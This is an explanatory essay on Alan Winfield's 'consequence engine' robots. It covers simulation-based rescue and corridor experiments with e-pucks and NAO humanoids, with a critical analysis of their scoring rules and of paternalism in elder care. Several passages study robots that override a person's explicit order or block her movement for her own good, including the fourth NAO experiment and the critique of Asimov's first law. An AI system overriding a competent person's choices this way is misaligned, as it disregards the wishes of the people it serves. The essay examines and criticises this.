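# Robots that simulate consequences and intervene to prevent harm, and the question of paternalism toward older people

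## What a consequence engine is

A consequence engine is a simulator inside a robot. Before the robot moves, the engine predicts how each possible next action would affect the robot and people nearby, and those predictions limit or decide what the robot does. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England in Bristol, proposed the design, and by 2014 his group had it running on small wheeled robots. A robot is ordinarily considered safe if it does no damage itself, but Winfield also wanted it to act when somebody else was about to get hurt.

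*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) starts with a person walking toward a hole deep enough to injure her badly. The hole is equally dangerous to a robot on an errand nearby. The robot can move ahead and to the left, straight ahead, or ahead and to the right, or it can stand still. If it goes left or stands still, it stays out of the hole but she falls in. If it goes straight ahead, they both fall in. If it goes right, it crosses her path and may bump into her before she reaches the edge. A robot designed only to avoid collisions would rule out going right.

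### The loop

The cycle begins with the robot sensing the position of every object around it. For moving objects, it also senses speed and direction, so that the engine can project their movements forward. The readings set up the internal model, a simulation of the robot and its surroundings that the robot runs while it operates. Winfield (2014), in *Robots with Internal Models*, lists the model's parts: a model of the world with its walls, holes and moving actors; a model of the robot's own sensors and motors; and a copy of the software that controls the real robot, so that the simulated robot reacts as the real one would.

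The engine then tests a list of candidate actions, four of them in the hole scene. For each one, it runs the simulation forward for a fixed time (the look-ahead), records where everyone ended up and whether anything collided, and resets the simulation to the present moment. It sends nothing back to the robot's controller until it has tested the whole list.

Each simulated outcome gets a harm score for the robot and another for the person. Winfield and colleagues suggest a scale on which 0 is safe, 10 is fatal and a low-speed collision rates about 4.

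| Candidate action | Harm to robot | Harm to person | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, person falls in |

In the last step, the robot selects an action. If the person would be equally safe whatever it does, it chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action that leaves her safest. Her scores here are 10, 10, 4 and 10, so the robot picks "ahead right", although standing still would have avoided any harm to itself. Because the rule compares her scores, the robot intervenes only where it can make a difference to her safety. If she were going to fall whatever it did, her four scores would be equal and the robot would protect itself.

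Read literally, the rule goes wrong in an ordinary case. Suppose the person is nowhere near the hole and would be harmed only if the robot turned right and hit her. Her scores are now 0, 0, 4 and 0. Because they differ, the second half of the rule applies, and it allows every action that leaves her unharmed, including driving into the hole. Winfield and colleagues offered the rule only as a form the logic might take, and their real robots calculated scores differently, but the example shows how much the robot's behaviour in this design depends on a few lines of code.

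The wheeled robots repeated the whole cycle every half second. Their simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate 300 seconds in each half second of computing. The experimenters divided this among about 30 candidate actions, looking 10 seconds ahead for each. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, moved the idea to humanoid robots and ran the loop about once a second. These speeds depend on very simple simulations. Winfield mentions a complex humanoid whose simulation ran at about a quarter of real time on a workstation. At that rate, half a second of computing would simulate an eighth of a second of a single action.

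Repeating the simulation also makes up for the engine's crude model of the person, which assumes that she will keep moving in a straight line at her present speed. People often don't, but each cycle discards the last prediction and starts from current positions, so the error shrinks as the robot gets closer to her.

### Beside the controller

A robot with a consequence engine still has an ordinary controller that carries out its tasks, and the robot can work normally with the engine switched off. The engine runs in parallel and moderates the controller's choices, which is why Winfield calls it a governor. In the humanoid work, this supervising part is called the ethical layer. It evaluates simulated actions against rules and selects or blocks them.

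A robot's ethical decisions don't have to be handled by a separate layer. In *An architecture for ethical robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) grant that people most likely make moral decisions with the same machinery as any other decision, but they give practical reasons for separating the two in a robot. A separate layer can check a behaviour just before the robot carries it out, and engineers can inspect the layer, or try to prove properties of it, without having to analyse the rest of the robot. They can also fit different versions for different places or users.

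In its purest form, a consequence engine only removes options. Winfield's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (Robohub, 2014) describes an engine that rules out bad actions and leaves the robot's controller to choose among the rest. He argued that such an engine cannot make a robot less safe, but his argument considers its two possible errors separately. Wrongly rejecting a safe action only makes the robot more cautious than it needs to be, and if the engine wrongly allows a dangerous action, the robot does what it might have done anyway. If both errors happen in the same cycle, however, the engine could rule out the safe action the controller was going to choose and leave only a dangerous one, making the robot less safe than it would be without the engine.

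Rescue is different because the robot begins something it would not otherwise have done. In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher (2018) found that most working systems that reason explicitly about ethics only veto or rank what an underlying program proposes. The rescue experiments are the clearest exception, because they were designed to divert the robot from its own task. Winfield's safety argument does not apply to them, since a false alarm sends the robot into the path of someone who was in no danger and whom it would otherwise have left alone.

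Rescue must also be among the options the engine considers, since it can select only from the actions it has simulated. In the hole scene, interception is one of just four possible moves, so it is simulated automatically. For larger robots, Vanderelst and Winfield suggest a module that adds such options. A robot in a factory hall, for instance, would always simulate stopping a worker who is approaching dangerous equipment.

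### Asimov's laws and the stand-in for a person

The rule in the hole scene resembles one from science fiction, as the experimenters noted. Isaac Asimov's robot stories rest on three laws. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless obeying would break the first law. And it must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the first two laws.

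Vanderelst and Winfield tested their humanoid robot using Asimov's laws of robotics. Asimov wrote these laws about robots and their dealings with people, whereas general theories such as utilitarianism, which tells agents to produce the most overall good, have no specific provisions for robots. The laws also have a strict order of priority, which researchers can check in a laboratory one conflict at a time, such as when a command conflicts with the robot's safety or with a person's safety.

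None of this was an endorsement of Asimov's laws. Winfield and colleagues remark that nobody has seriously proposed them for real robots, and Vanderelst and Winfield doubt that they would suit many practical applications, "if any". Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, reports general agreement that they are unfit for real use. A common complaint is that the laws can conflict. Vanderelst and Winfield answer that the best-known alternative, a ranked set of duties from medical ethics, has the same problem. Its designers avoid conflicts by re-ranking the duties case by case, and one could do the same with Asimov's laws. That seems right, but the laws have another problem for an older person at home. The first law makes no exception for someone who knows about a hazard and goes ahead anyway. Because obedience ranks below that law, the robot would disregard an order to stay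 out of the way once it predicted harm.

The experiments could not have shown this, because a second robot played the person. In the first version, this proxy human was the same kind of wheeled robot as the rescuer, but it had no consequence engine and could not sense the hole, so it would roll in unless something turned it aside. With a proxy, nobody gets hurt and the experimenters can repeat a run as often as they like. But a proxy is also much closer than a real person to the engine's model of a person. It moves more or less straight, veers off when something comes near, and has no reason for going where it goes. Winfield (2018), in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, acknowledges that the rescuer's model by default treats the person as irresponsibly unaware of the danger, and a robot that cannot sense the hole is in fact unaware of it.

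### Where the idea came from

Control engineers have long used internal models. These are usually differential equations that describe the machine under control and represent its surroundings only as disturbances. A consequence engine also simulates the surroundings, including the other actors in them.

Winfield draws on John Holland, who observed in 1992, writing about complex adaptive systems, that an internal model lets a system look ahead to the results of an action without committing to it. He also draws on Owen Holland, who worked on machine consciousness and pursued the idea of putting a simulator inside a robot so that it could try out movements before making them. Owen Holland and a colleague named this ability "functional imagination". By 2006, one research team had built a four-legged robot that learned a model of its own body and used it to recover from damage, though it simulated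 only itself. Vaughan and Zuluaga had simulated both a robot and its environment, in what Winfield thinks may be the first demonstration of a robot using simulation to avoid unsafe actions.

The other source is a work of philosophy, Daniel Dennett's *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), which sorts creatures by how they come up with behaviour and test it. Darwinian creatures adapt only through natural selection. Skinnerian creatures try things out and repeat whatever is rewarded, which works as long as an early mistake doesn't kill them. Popperian creatures, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, try out possible actions in an inner model and discard the bad ones. Winfield calls a robot with a consequence engine an artificial Popperian creature, but he does not claim that it is sentient.

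He had been writing and speaking about such robots for a couple of years before anyone built one. Christian Blum, a doctoral student visiting from the Humboldt University of Berlin, got the engine working in the first half of 2014.

### Other ways to predict or judge an action

Most earlier designs for ethical robots relied on logic. Ronald Arkin's ethical governor for autonomous weapons, as Dennis and Fisher describe it, intercepts any proposed use of lethal force, puts the evidence into logical form and vetoes the action if it breaks a prohibition or leaves an obligation unmet. Such a system must be given its facts in advance. In the hole scene, a consequence engine produces the key fact, that the person will be in the hole in a few seconds unless something changes, but the robot still needs a rule to judge that fact. The two approaches are therefore complementary, and Vanderelst and Winfield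 present theirs as an addition to logic.

A robot could also look outcomes up instead of simulating them. It might store a table of what follows from delivering a package to each room, or use a neural network trained to link actions with results. Lookup probably takes less computing, but simulation can give a correct answer for an arrangement of people and hazards that the robot has never encountered. Winfield emphasized that designers would therefore no longer have to list every hazard beforehand. His claim covers only hazards that the robot can perceive and the simulator can represent, and the 2014 trials did not test it because the programmers had written the arena into the simulation in advance.

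In Robohub's *how ethical is your ethical robot*, Winfield argued that rules about outcomes are much easier to build than rules about duty or character, because a robot can estimate consequences. But a consequence engine's decisions leave out anything its simulator cannot represent. Dennis and Fisher point out that simulation can predict threats to safety but is no good at establishing risks to a person's free will and autonomy.

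### Older people and paternalism

The omission matters little in the hole scene, since hardly anyone wants to fall into a hole, but it becomes serious when the person may have chosen the risk. Paternalism is interfering with a person's choice, without their consent, for their own good. A person is competent to make a particular decision, or has decision-making capacity for it, if they can understand, weigh and communicate it.

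The question becomes pressing in the care of older people. Engineers are developing robots for care and companionship, which would meet hazards such as stairs, a wet floor or a skipped pill in homes where the person may have managed for decades. Some older people have lost the capacity to decide about these things, but many have not. A robot cannot determine which group a woman belongs to from a sensor that tracks how she walks. Winfield adds that a care robot will probably have a model of the person it cares for, perhaps one specific to her, while she has no model of the robot, or a wrong one.

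Dennis and Fisher give an example of what a robot might do instead. People are allowed to smoke in their own homes, and society tries to make sure they know the risks. A home robot could check that the owner knows the risks and, if she does, let her smoke from then on without intervening. The selection rule in the hole scene has no way to take into account whether a person knows the risks.

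## Wheeled robots that keep clear of others and cut off a walker

The hole scene began as a thought experiment. Winfield and colleagues tested it with e-pucks, wheeled robots about the size of a hockey puck, on a pitch marked out for robot football. One e-puck was the rescuer and one or two others stood in for humans. Blum also used the engine for the opposite job, getting a robot down a crowded corridor without coming near anybody. Both experiments mostly worked, but a larger robot in someone's home would run into the difficulties that remained, with far less help from its surroundings.

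### Why the rule picks a collision

In the hole scene, the selection rule sends the robot into the person's path because the collision scores 4 for her, while each of the other three actions scores 10.

The robot would run into her whether the collision scored 1, 4 or 9, because the rule selects the action with the lowest number in her column. It would hold back only if the collision scored a full 10, because then all four scores would match. A low-speed bump that barely affects a fit adult could knock down a frail 85-year-old and break her hip, but raising the score from 4 to 8 to reflect that would not change the robot's behaviour. The rule also ignores the robot's own column, so the robot would block her even if doing so destroyed it.

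The scores also ignore probability. Winfield and colleagues give a 10 to any action predicted to end in the hole, however likely the fall is. One could instead multiply the harm of a fall by its probability, p. Standing still then has an expected harm of 10p, while the collision has a harm of 4 whether or not she was going to fall, so blocking her is better only when p is above 0.4. If the collision were scored 8, p would have to be above 0.8. An engine using this method would need an estimate of how often its predictions are wrong, which the 2014 robot did not have.

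### Thirty futures every half second

The number of candidate actions an engine can test depends on how many times faster than real time its simulator runs (s), how long each cycle lasts (c) and the look-ahead (T). In one cycle the simulator gets through s × c seconds of simulated time, so the engine can test

N = (s × c) / T

actions. For the e-pucks that was (600 × 0.5) / 10 = 30. Winfield and colleagues counted only the simulating, because the rest of the cycle took next to no time.

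A longer look-ahead or a faster cycle left the engine fewer actions to choose from. A proxy human covered 70 cm in 10 seconds, so with a 10-second look-ahead the engine could predict a fall while the proxy was still 70 cm from the hole. A 5-second look-ahead would have allowed 60 actions, but the engine would have detected the danger only at 35 cm, giving the rescuer half as long to get there. Running the cycle four times a second instead of twice would have given the engine more recent positions but only 15 actions to choose from.

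### From four moves to a grid

The diagram shows four hand-picked moves, but for the real robots, Winfield and colleagues generated the candidate actions by laying a six-by-five grid of target points over a one-metre square around the hole and the rescuer's destination. Each action was an instruction to drive to one of these points, some of which lay inside the hole. The arena measured 2.2 by 1.8 metres, and covering all of it at the same density would have taken about 120 points, four times what the engine could simulate.

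The team calculated the thirty pairs of scores from potential functions, a common tool in robot navigation, instead of writing them by hand. A potential function gives every point on the floor a number, like the height of the ground on a hillside, and the robot moves downhill. One function sloped toward the rescuer's destination and replaced the robot's column in the original table. A stronger one sloped toward any robot that the simulation showed to be in danger, and was flat otherwise. The engine added the two functions at each grid point. The ethical layer then took account of the predicted danger to every robot, which replaced the person's column.

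Winfield and colleagues remark that the stronger function wasn't necessary, but it made the rescuer react much faster. It also changed the rule slightly. In the if-then version, the person's safety comes before everything else. On the real robots, that priority depended partly on one slope being steeper than another, and someone had to choose how steep. The team also dropped the value of 4 for a collision and put no penalty on getting close to another robot, since the e-pucks' infrared sensors kept them from colliding.

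### Alone, then with one proxy human

In the first trial the rescuer was alone in the arena. The experimenters chose its start and destination so that the direct route ran through the hole, and its potential function alone would have driven it in. In every run, the engine simulated the thirty actions, penalised those that ended in the hole and so steered the robot around the edge.

Then they added a proxy human. It started at the near side of the arena, facing the hole, and was programmed only to drive straight and turn away from anything its infrared sensors detected.

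In a typical run the rescuer set off toward its destination on the same path as before. About 4 seconds in, the simulation predicted that the proxy would fall into the hole, and the rescuer left its route. By 5.6 seconds it was blocking the proxy's way. The proxy's infrared sensors detected an obstacle, and its avoidance program turned it aside. By 9.4 seconds the danger had passed and the rescuer was back on course, and it reached its destination at 14.8 seconds. The robots came close to each other but avoided the collision that the table had scored at 4.

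The rescue succeeded in every run, though Winfield and colleagues do not state how many runs there were. A bigger gap is that every proxy started out aimed at the hole. The team ran no trial in which a proxy passed beside the hole, or headed toward it and then turned away unprompted. The trials therefore measure how often the robot misses a rescue, but not how often it would cut off somebody who was in no danger. In a private home, needless blocking would matter at least as much as a missed rescue.

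### Two proxy humans and one rescuer

Winfield and colleagues felt their paper needed more than "we built it and it works just fine", so they added a second proxy human. Both proxies started facing the hole at the same distance from it, and the rescuer started where it had before.

The if-then rule doesn't determine which of two people the robot should go to, because it has only one column for "the human". Each choice produces a score for each person. Going to one leaves the scores at 4 and 10, and going to the other leaves them at 10 and 4, so the total is 14 either way.

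The team ran the trial 33 times. The rescuer saved one proxy in 16 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14 (42%). In those 14 runs, it let both go into the hole even though it had time to save one.

The video recordings showed why the rescues failed. In one of them the engine detected danger to both proxies at 5.7 seconds. The rescuer started toward one, then turned toward the other, and by 10.5 seconds it was too late to save either. At 14.8 seconds it turned back toward its destination, and it arrived at 21.2. Winfield and colleagues call this dithering. It happens because the engine discards its previous simulations every half second and decides again, with no record of which proxy the rescuer was already driving toward. When the two dangers are almost equal, a tiny change in position is enough to reverse the decision, and the rescuer loses time with each reversal. In 2018, Winfield looked back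 on the experiments and described the robot as "pathologically indecisive".

The robot did as well as it did because of noise. Real robots never start in exactly the same place or at exactly the same moment, so in some runs the engine detected danger to one proxy one cycle, or half a second, before it detected danger to the other. That was enough to commit the rescuer to the first proxy. Once it had turned that proxy away, the situation was the same as with a single proxy, and if enough time remained it went after the other one too. In a perfectly symmetrical trial the robot could not have broken the tie, so chance decided which proxy it saved.

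Over the 33 runs, the rescuer saved 22 of 66 proxies. If it had picked one proxy at random in each run and stuck with it, and had rescued it as reliably as when there was only one proxy, it would have saved at least 33. Winfield and colleagues chose not to program a tie-break because they wanted to test a balanced dilemma, and because they held that a rule for choosing between two people should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds.

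That seems right about a rule that prefers one kind of person to another, such as a child to an adult, but it is less convincing as a reason for having no rule at all. A robot that picks at random and then sticks with that choice makes no judgement about whose life counts for more, and it is hard to think of an ethical view on which saving neither person is better than saving one. A reader commenting on Winfield's blog pointed out that a robot in Asimov's *The Robots of Dawn* does this when faced with two equal harms.

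The engine started afresh each cycle, which caused the dithering but also let the rescuer correct a bad prediction as it approached a proxy. A robot that committed to a rescue would be slower to detect that the person had already turned away.

### What the arena made easy

The hole was a virtual 60 cm square in the software. The experimenters' system gave the rescuer the hole's position, but they withheld it from the proxy, so the proxy could not sense the hole.

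Detecting a real hole is harder. *Multi-layer robotic controller for enhancing the safety of mobile robot navigation*, a paper on smart wheelchairs, tests its controller in a simulated copy of a university corridor in Italy. The simulation includes ten 20 cm holes in the floor, which the paper treats as hazards that the wheelchair's own sensors cannot detect, even though those sensors include a laser rangefinder and a camera angled down at the floor.

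The rescuer also did not detect the other robots with its own sensors, except at very short range. Each e-puck wore a hat with reflective markers, and an overhead motion-capture system tracked the robots' positions. The simulator needed more computing power than the robot had, so it ran on a laptop that sent its results over WiFi. To reduce network traffic, the team ran the rest of the engine and the action selection on the laptop as well. Winfield told Elektor, an electronics magazine, that accurate sensing was one of the hard unsolved problems and that a practical ethical robot was "still a long way ahead".

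The proxy was the most helpful simplification because it could react to the rescuer in only one way. The rescuer never stopped it by force, but drove close enough to trigger a reflex that the experimenters had programmed into it. A person with a robot heading toward her might stop or step around it, but she might also trip over it or push it out of the way. A consequence engine is supposed to predict the harm that comes from any of these reactions, whereas the 2014 engine had only one reaction to consider.

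### The corridor

The same engine can serve a robot that only has to keep out of people's way. Blum, Winfield and Hafner (2018), in *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, had in mind a hospital porter robot or a museum guide moving quickly among people who aren't looking where they are going, perhaps because they are on their phones. In their experiment, an e-puck with a consequence engine had to travel the length of a corridor 2.2 metres long and 1 metre wide, at a top speed of 10 cm per second. Five proxy humans started at random positions and angles in its path. They drove straight ahead until their infrared sensors made them turn away from a wall or another robot.

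Blum and colleagues counted a candidate action as unsafe if the simulation showed any other robot coming within 22 cm at any point. They gave each action a base value, which was higher the further it took the robot down the corridor and slightly lower if it strayed from the centre line. They then subtracted about a hundred times the largest base value from any unsafe action, which in practice ruled it out. The robot took the action with the highest remaining value.

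This scoring is cruder than the one in the hole scene because it does not distinguish a bad outcome from a worse one. If every action broke the 22 cm limit, each would lose the same amount, and by this formula the robot would choose whichever took it furthest down the corridor, relying on its infrared sensors to prevent a crash.

Computing capacity was again limited, so Blum and colleagues had the engine ignore any robot or target point outside an "attention area" around the robot. They made this area smaller behind the robot than in front, as in many prey animals, because the robot was moving away from whatever was behind it. With these restrictions, the engine ran about nine simulations per cycle.

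For comparison, the experimenters also ran the robot without the engine. It drove straight for the far end and used only its infrared sensors, which work at a range of a few centimetres. The starting positions were the same for both versions, and the experimenters randomly assigned the physical e-pucks to their roles so that one faulty robot couldn't skew the results. Each version ran 54 times with real robots and 88 times in simulation.

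| Average per run | Real robots, infrared only | Real robots, engine | Simulated, infrared only | Simulated, engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time with another robot within 22 cm | 25.2% | 2.0% | 22.3% | 0.3% |
| Distance travelled | 1.93 m | 2.65 m | 1.93 m | 2.45 m |
| Time taken | 19.6 s | 31.6 s | 25.3 s | 35.8 s |

With real robots, the time spent too close to somebody fell from about five seconds per trip to a little over half a second. Blum and colleagues report that trips took about 50% more time and covered 30% more distance. For the real robots alone, the increases were nearer 60% and 37%, and the length of a trip also became much less predictable. In Robohub's *Simulation-based internal models for safer robots* (2018), Winfield wrote that the danger fell to zero, but this is true only of the simulated runs, and only after rounding.

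The improvement in personal space is large, but the infrared-only robot also avoided collisions. It let others come closer than 22 cm because its sensors didn't reach that far, whereas the robot with the engine received the exact position of every robot around it from the overhead tracking system. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the gain came from prediction and how much from longer-range sensing. Blum and colleagues did not test a robot with the same tracking data and a simple instruction to steer away from anything nearer than 22 cm, which would have been a fairer comparison.

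The researchers also varied the safety distance. For the infrared-only robot, time in danger rises roughly in line with the distance, because a larger circle around it is more likely to contain another robot. The engine keeps its robot almost entirely safe up to a certain distance, then fails abruptly once the circle no longer fits between the other robots. Preliminary tests put this limit a little above 20 cm, so the main experiment ran close to it. A robot required to keep a large distance from everyone in a busy hospital corridor might not be able to get through at all.

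### How predictions go wrong

The simulated robots did better than the real ones because in simulation the robot's internal model and the world around it are the same program, so its predictions are nearly perfect. The real robots' predictions were less accurate. Roboticists call this difference between simulation and reality the reality gap, and here it accounts for the rise from 0.3% to 2.0%.

Blum and colleagues measured how far a simulator's predictions were from the robots' actual movements. They recorded the paths of six robots driving around for 489 seconds and had the simulator predict the same movements over a range of look-aheads. The median error, as a share of the distance travelled, grew steadily as the look-ahead got longer. They blamed most of this on the tracking system rather than the simulator. Its coordinates were about 3 degrees out because they were set using a calibration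 plate that someone had placed on the floor by hand. At a distance of one metre, that puts a wall about 5 cm from where the simulator has it, so even an excellent simulator would give bad predictions.

Other errors came from the model of the robots' bodies. The simulated e-pucks sometimes got stuck on walls, probably because their virtual infrared sensors responded too weakly. Blum and colleagues could not fix this without making the simulated paths match the real ones less closely. It happened in 10% to 20% of the purely simulated runs, which they discarded. On the real robots, small irregularities in movement resolved the problem, the second time that noise had helped.

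Another mismatch is that the infrared-only robot moved faster in reality than in simulation. The real robot covered 1.93 metres in 19.6 seconds (9.8 cm per second), while the simulated one took 25.3 seconds to cover the same distance (7.6 cm per second). Blum and colleagues call the agreement between simulation and reality remarkably close, which is true of distance and danger but not of speed. If the simulator inside the real robot was slow by the same amount, it would have misplaced a robot driving at full speed by about 22 cm over a 10-second look-ahead, which is the whole safety distance. It is unclear whether the onboard simulator was this slow, because tracking error dominated their direct measurements.

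Repeating the loop every half second corrects much of this as the robots get closer. It also compensates for a simplification in the planning. The engine simulates each candidate action as if the robot will continue it for the whole look-ahead, although the robot will choose again half a second later. It therefore never tests "go forward, then swerve". Testing every sequence of two actions would address this, but 30 actions make 900 pairs. At 10 simulated seconds each, they would take 15 seconds to compute, thirty times the half second available, and longer sequences would multiply the number of simulations again.

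Repeating a simulation cannot make up for a wrong model of what somebody else is going to do. In the corridor, the engine simulated the proxies with the same program that controlled them, an advantage no care robot will have. That program included the rules for how sharply they would turn at walls and away from each other. Blum and colleagues argue that simple models also work for people in some settings, such as pedestrians on a pavement or crowds trying to escape in a panic. In these settings, a person's particular reasons make little difference to where she goes next.

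Robots running identical consequence engines could still mispredict each other. In a follow-up that Winfield calls the pedestrian experiment, two e-pucks with these engines drove toward each other, each assuming that the other would carry straight on. In four runs out of five they passed without trouble, usually because one turned first. In the other run both turned at the same moment, into each other's path, and they shuffled back and forth before getting past, as two people do on a narrow pavement. Each engine's prediction was wrong because the other robot was also predicting and turning to avoid a collision. A person who sees a robot coming will also predict and react, and the robot in the hole experiment had no model of that.

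A longer look-ahead gives more warning, but Blum and colleagues found that it also makes the robot more cautious. The further ahead the engine simulates, the more likely it is to find something dangerous along the path, and an engine that looked infinitely far ahead would rule out every action and leave the robot unable to act. They therefore let the look-ahead vary between 7.5 and 15 seconds. After a safe prediction, the engine lengthened it by half for the next cycle. After a dangerous one, the engine shortened it by a fifth and immediately ran the simulation again. A few dangerous predictions in a row bring the look-ahead from 15 seconds down to the minimum, so the engine could stop considering a danger more than about 7.5 seconds away.

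The same effect would make a rescue robot intervene unnecessarily. An e-puck covers at most a metre in 10 seconds, but an older woman walking at, say, 0.8 metres per second covers 8 metres, which is longer than most rooms. A straight-line prediction over that distance would have her walking into the stove on her way to the sink, or down the stairs when she was about to turn into the bathroom. The engine would revise its forecast half a second later and drop the alarm after she turned. But a rescuer has to set off early to arrive in time, so it has to act on its earliest forecast, which is the least reliable.

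## A humanoid that blocks a walker, and the same code with one line changed

A straight-line forecast would cause fewer false alarms if the robot could tell where the walker was going. When Vanderelst and Winfield moved the consequence engine from e-pucks to humanoids, they gave it a simple way to guess the walker's destination. The rescuer and the proxy human were both NAOs, robots 60 cm tall that can walk, speak and recognise short phrases. Vanderelst and Winfield also had two NAOs play a gambling game, in which changing one line of code made a helpful robot compete with the player or mislead it.

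### Guessing the walker's goal

The arena measured 3 by 2.5 metres and held two small tables, A and B, where the robots could go. For each experiment, Vanderelst and Winfield labelled one table dangerous in the software. Overhead cameras again supplied the robots' positions, now 30 times a second.

The experimenters had programmed the proxy to turn its head toward whichever of the two tables it was walking to, so its goal was easy to guess. The rescuer compared the direction of the proxy's gaze with the direction of each table and took the closer match as the goal. This method cannot conclude that the walker is going somewhere else. If a woman glanced at the cooker on her way to the door, the robot would predict for that moment that she was walking to the cooker.

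The rescuer then predicted that the proxy would walk straight to its guessed goal, and considered at most five actions, compared with the e-pucks' thirty. It could walk to either table or to one of three points spaced evenly along the proxy's path. It dropped any point that the proxy would reach first, and if the proxy was standing still it considered only the tables. Vanderelst and Winfield kept the list short to save computing time, and they cite a modelling study in which people seemed to weigh only two or three strategies at once.

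For each candidate action, the engine simulated both robots walking in straight lines and halted them if they came within half a metre of each other. A collision-avoidance program on the real NAOs did the same, so the rescuer could block the proxy just by standing in its way.

The proxy's top speed was about 0.03 metres per second and the rescuer's about 0.08. The experimenters made the proxy slower so that the rescuer could intercept it over a larger area. The rescuer decided about once a second, so the proxy moved at most about 3 cm between decisions. An older woman walking at 0.8 metres per second would move 80 cm in that time. She would cross the arena in under four seconds, while the rescuer covered 30 cm.

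In an earlier version of the paper, Vanderelst and Winfield gave 0.05 metres per second as the speed below which the proxy counted as standing still. The proxy could not walk that fast, so it would always have counted as standing still, and the engine would have considered only the two tables and never a point along the proxy's path. The journal version gives 0.005, so the earlier figure was presumably a slip.

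The rescuer's model of the person rested on four assumptions: she walks straight to her goal, she is less safe the closer she gets to the dangerous table, she stops within half a metre of the rescuer, and she likes her orders to be followed. Only the last is about what she wants, and it concerns the robot's actions rather than her own.

### A safety score based on distance

The engine scored safety with an S-shaped curve:

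safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here d is the predicted final distance, in metres, from the dangerous table. The same curve served for the person and for the robot.

| Final distance from the hazard | Safety score |
|---|---|
| 0 m | 0.08 |
| 0.25 m | 0.50 |
| 0.36 m | 0.75 |
| 0.5 m | 0.92 |
| 1 m | more than 0.99 |

The 0.25 sets the distance at which the score is one half, and the 10 sets how steeply it rises. Vanderelst and Winfield chose both numbers arbitrarily and found that other values gave similar results. That is plausible in an arena where nobody had any reason to be at the dangerous table. They counted the person as in danger if her predicted score was 0.75 or less, which meant she would be within 36 cm of the hazard. In a kitchen, the same rule would count a woman as in danger whenever she stood at the cooker to make dinner.

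The score also shows a mismatch between the simulation and the real robots. The collision-avoidance program stopped the NAOs half a metre from the tables as well as from each other, so an unblocked proxy should have halted about 50 cm from the dangerous table, where its safety score would have been 0.92. The engine instead simulated it walking all the way to the table and gave it 0.08. By the experiment's own measure, the danger seems to have existed only in the rescuer's simulation. None of the four experiments tested this by letting the proxy walk toward the dangerous table with no rescuer to stop it.

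### One number for three laws

Vanderelst and Winfield combined the three concerns of Asimov's laws (the person's safety, her orders and the robot's own safety) into a single desirability score, D. Let H be the person's predicted safety and R the robot's. Let O be 1 if the robot carries out her order, −1 if it disregards the order and 0 if she gave none. Then:

If H is above 0.75: D = R + O ? 0.75

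If H is 0.75 or less: D = H

The question mark stands for a sign missing from text copies of the paper. The plus sign appears in those copies, so the missing one is probably "times" or "minus". Working through the experiments with each sign shows which is more likely.

The ethical layer imposed the action with the highest D, but only if it beat the next best by at least 0.2. This margin was meant to keep a robot from switching back and forth over tiny differences, as the e-puck had done between two proxies.

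In the first experiment, the proxy stood still and gave no order. The rescuer set out for the dangerous table, but the ethical layer redirected it to the safe one. The second was the same except that the proxy ordered the rescuer to the dangerous table, and the rescuer obeyed. In the third, the proxy walked toward the dangerous table while the rescuer was on its way to the safe one. The rescuer turned aside and stopped the proxy, ending up closer to the danger than the proxy. The fourth repeated the third, but the proxy had ordered the rescuer to the safe table. The rescuer blocked the proxy first and then carried out the order.

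The code was the same throughout except for the starting goals and the choice of dangerous table. Vanderelst and Winfield plot five trials of each experiment and report the intended behaviour every time. But five successes out of five are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 45%, at 95% confidence.

The next table gives the scores for the action the rescuer took and for its main alternative. The scores are based on the assumptions that the physical tables were at least a metre apart and that a rescuer blocking the proxy ended up half a metre from the dangerous one.

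| Experiment | Rescuer's action | Alternative | Scores with "times" | Scores with "minus" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Self-preservation | Go to safe table | Go to dangerous table | 1.00 against 0.08 | 0.25 against −0.67 |
| 2. Obedience | Go to dangerous table as ordered | Go to safe table | 0.83 against 0.25 | 0.33 against −0.75 |
| 3. Rescue | Block the proxy | Go to safe table | 0.92 against 0.08 | 0.17 against 0.08 |
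| 4. Rescue against an order | Block the proxy | Go to safe table as ordered | 0.17 against 0.08 | −0.83 against 0.08 |

With "minus", the formula fails in the fourth experiment, because stopping the proxy well clear of the table could never score above −0.75. With "times", the rescuer's action scores higher in all four experiments, but by only 0.10 in the fourth. Even a rescuer that stayed completely safe would score 0.25 for blocking, which is 0.17 more than for obeying and still below the 0.2 margin. By the journal's formula and margin, the rescuer should have walked to the safe table and let the proxy carry on into danger.

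The margin probably worked differently. In the earlier version of the paper, Vanderelst and Winfield required a gap of 0.2 between the best action and the worst. In the fourth experiment the worst action was walking to the dangerous table, which scores −0.67 if the rescuer gets there first, so the gap is wide enough for the rescue to go ahead. Measuring from the worst action also avoids an absurd result in the third experiment. Two interception points 75 cm and 50 cm from the danger would score 0.99 and 0.92, and a robot that needed a gap of 0.2 between its two best options would do nothing because those scores are too close. "Times" together with the older margin reproduces all four results. Vanderelst and Winfield deposited their code in a public repository, and checking it could settle the matter.

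### When an order outweighs a rescue

Even on this reading, the formula does not always put the person's safety first. Suppose she is already near the hazard and the robot can stop her only from a point 30 cm from the hazard, where its own safety is 0.62. If she has given no order, blocking her scores 0.62 and letting her go scores 0.08, so the robot blocks her. If she has told it to go to the other table, blocking her scores 0.62 − 0.75 = −0.13. Letting her go now scores higher, so the robot follows an order that had nothing to do with her own safety. The same happens for any blocking position closer than about 41 cm to the hazard.

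The problem comes from comparing scores produced by two different rules. If the robot disobeys her and saves her, the first line of the formula subtracts 0.75 for disobedience. If it obeys and she comes to harm, the second line applies, and her order has no effect on the score.

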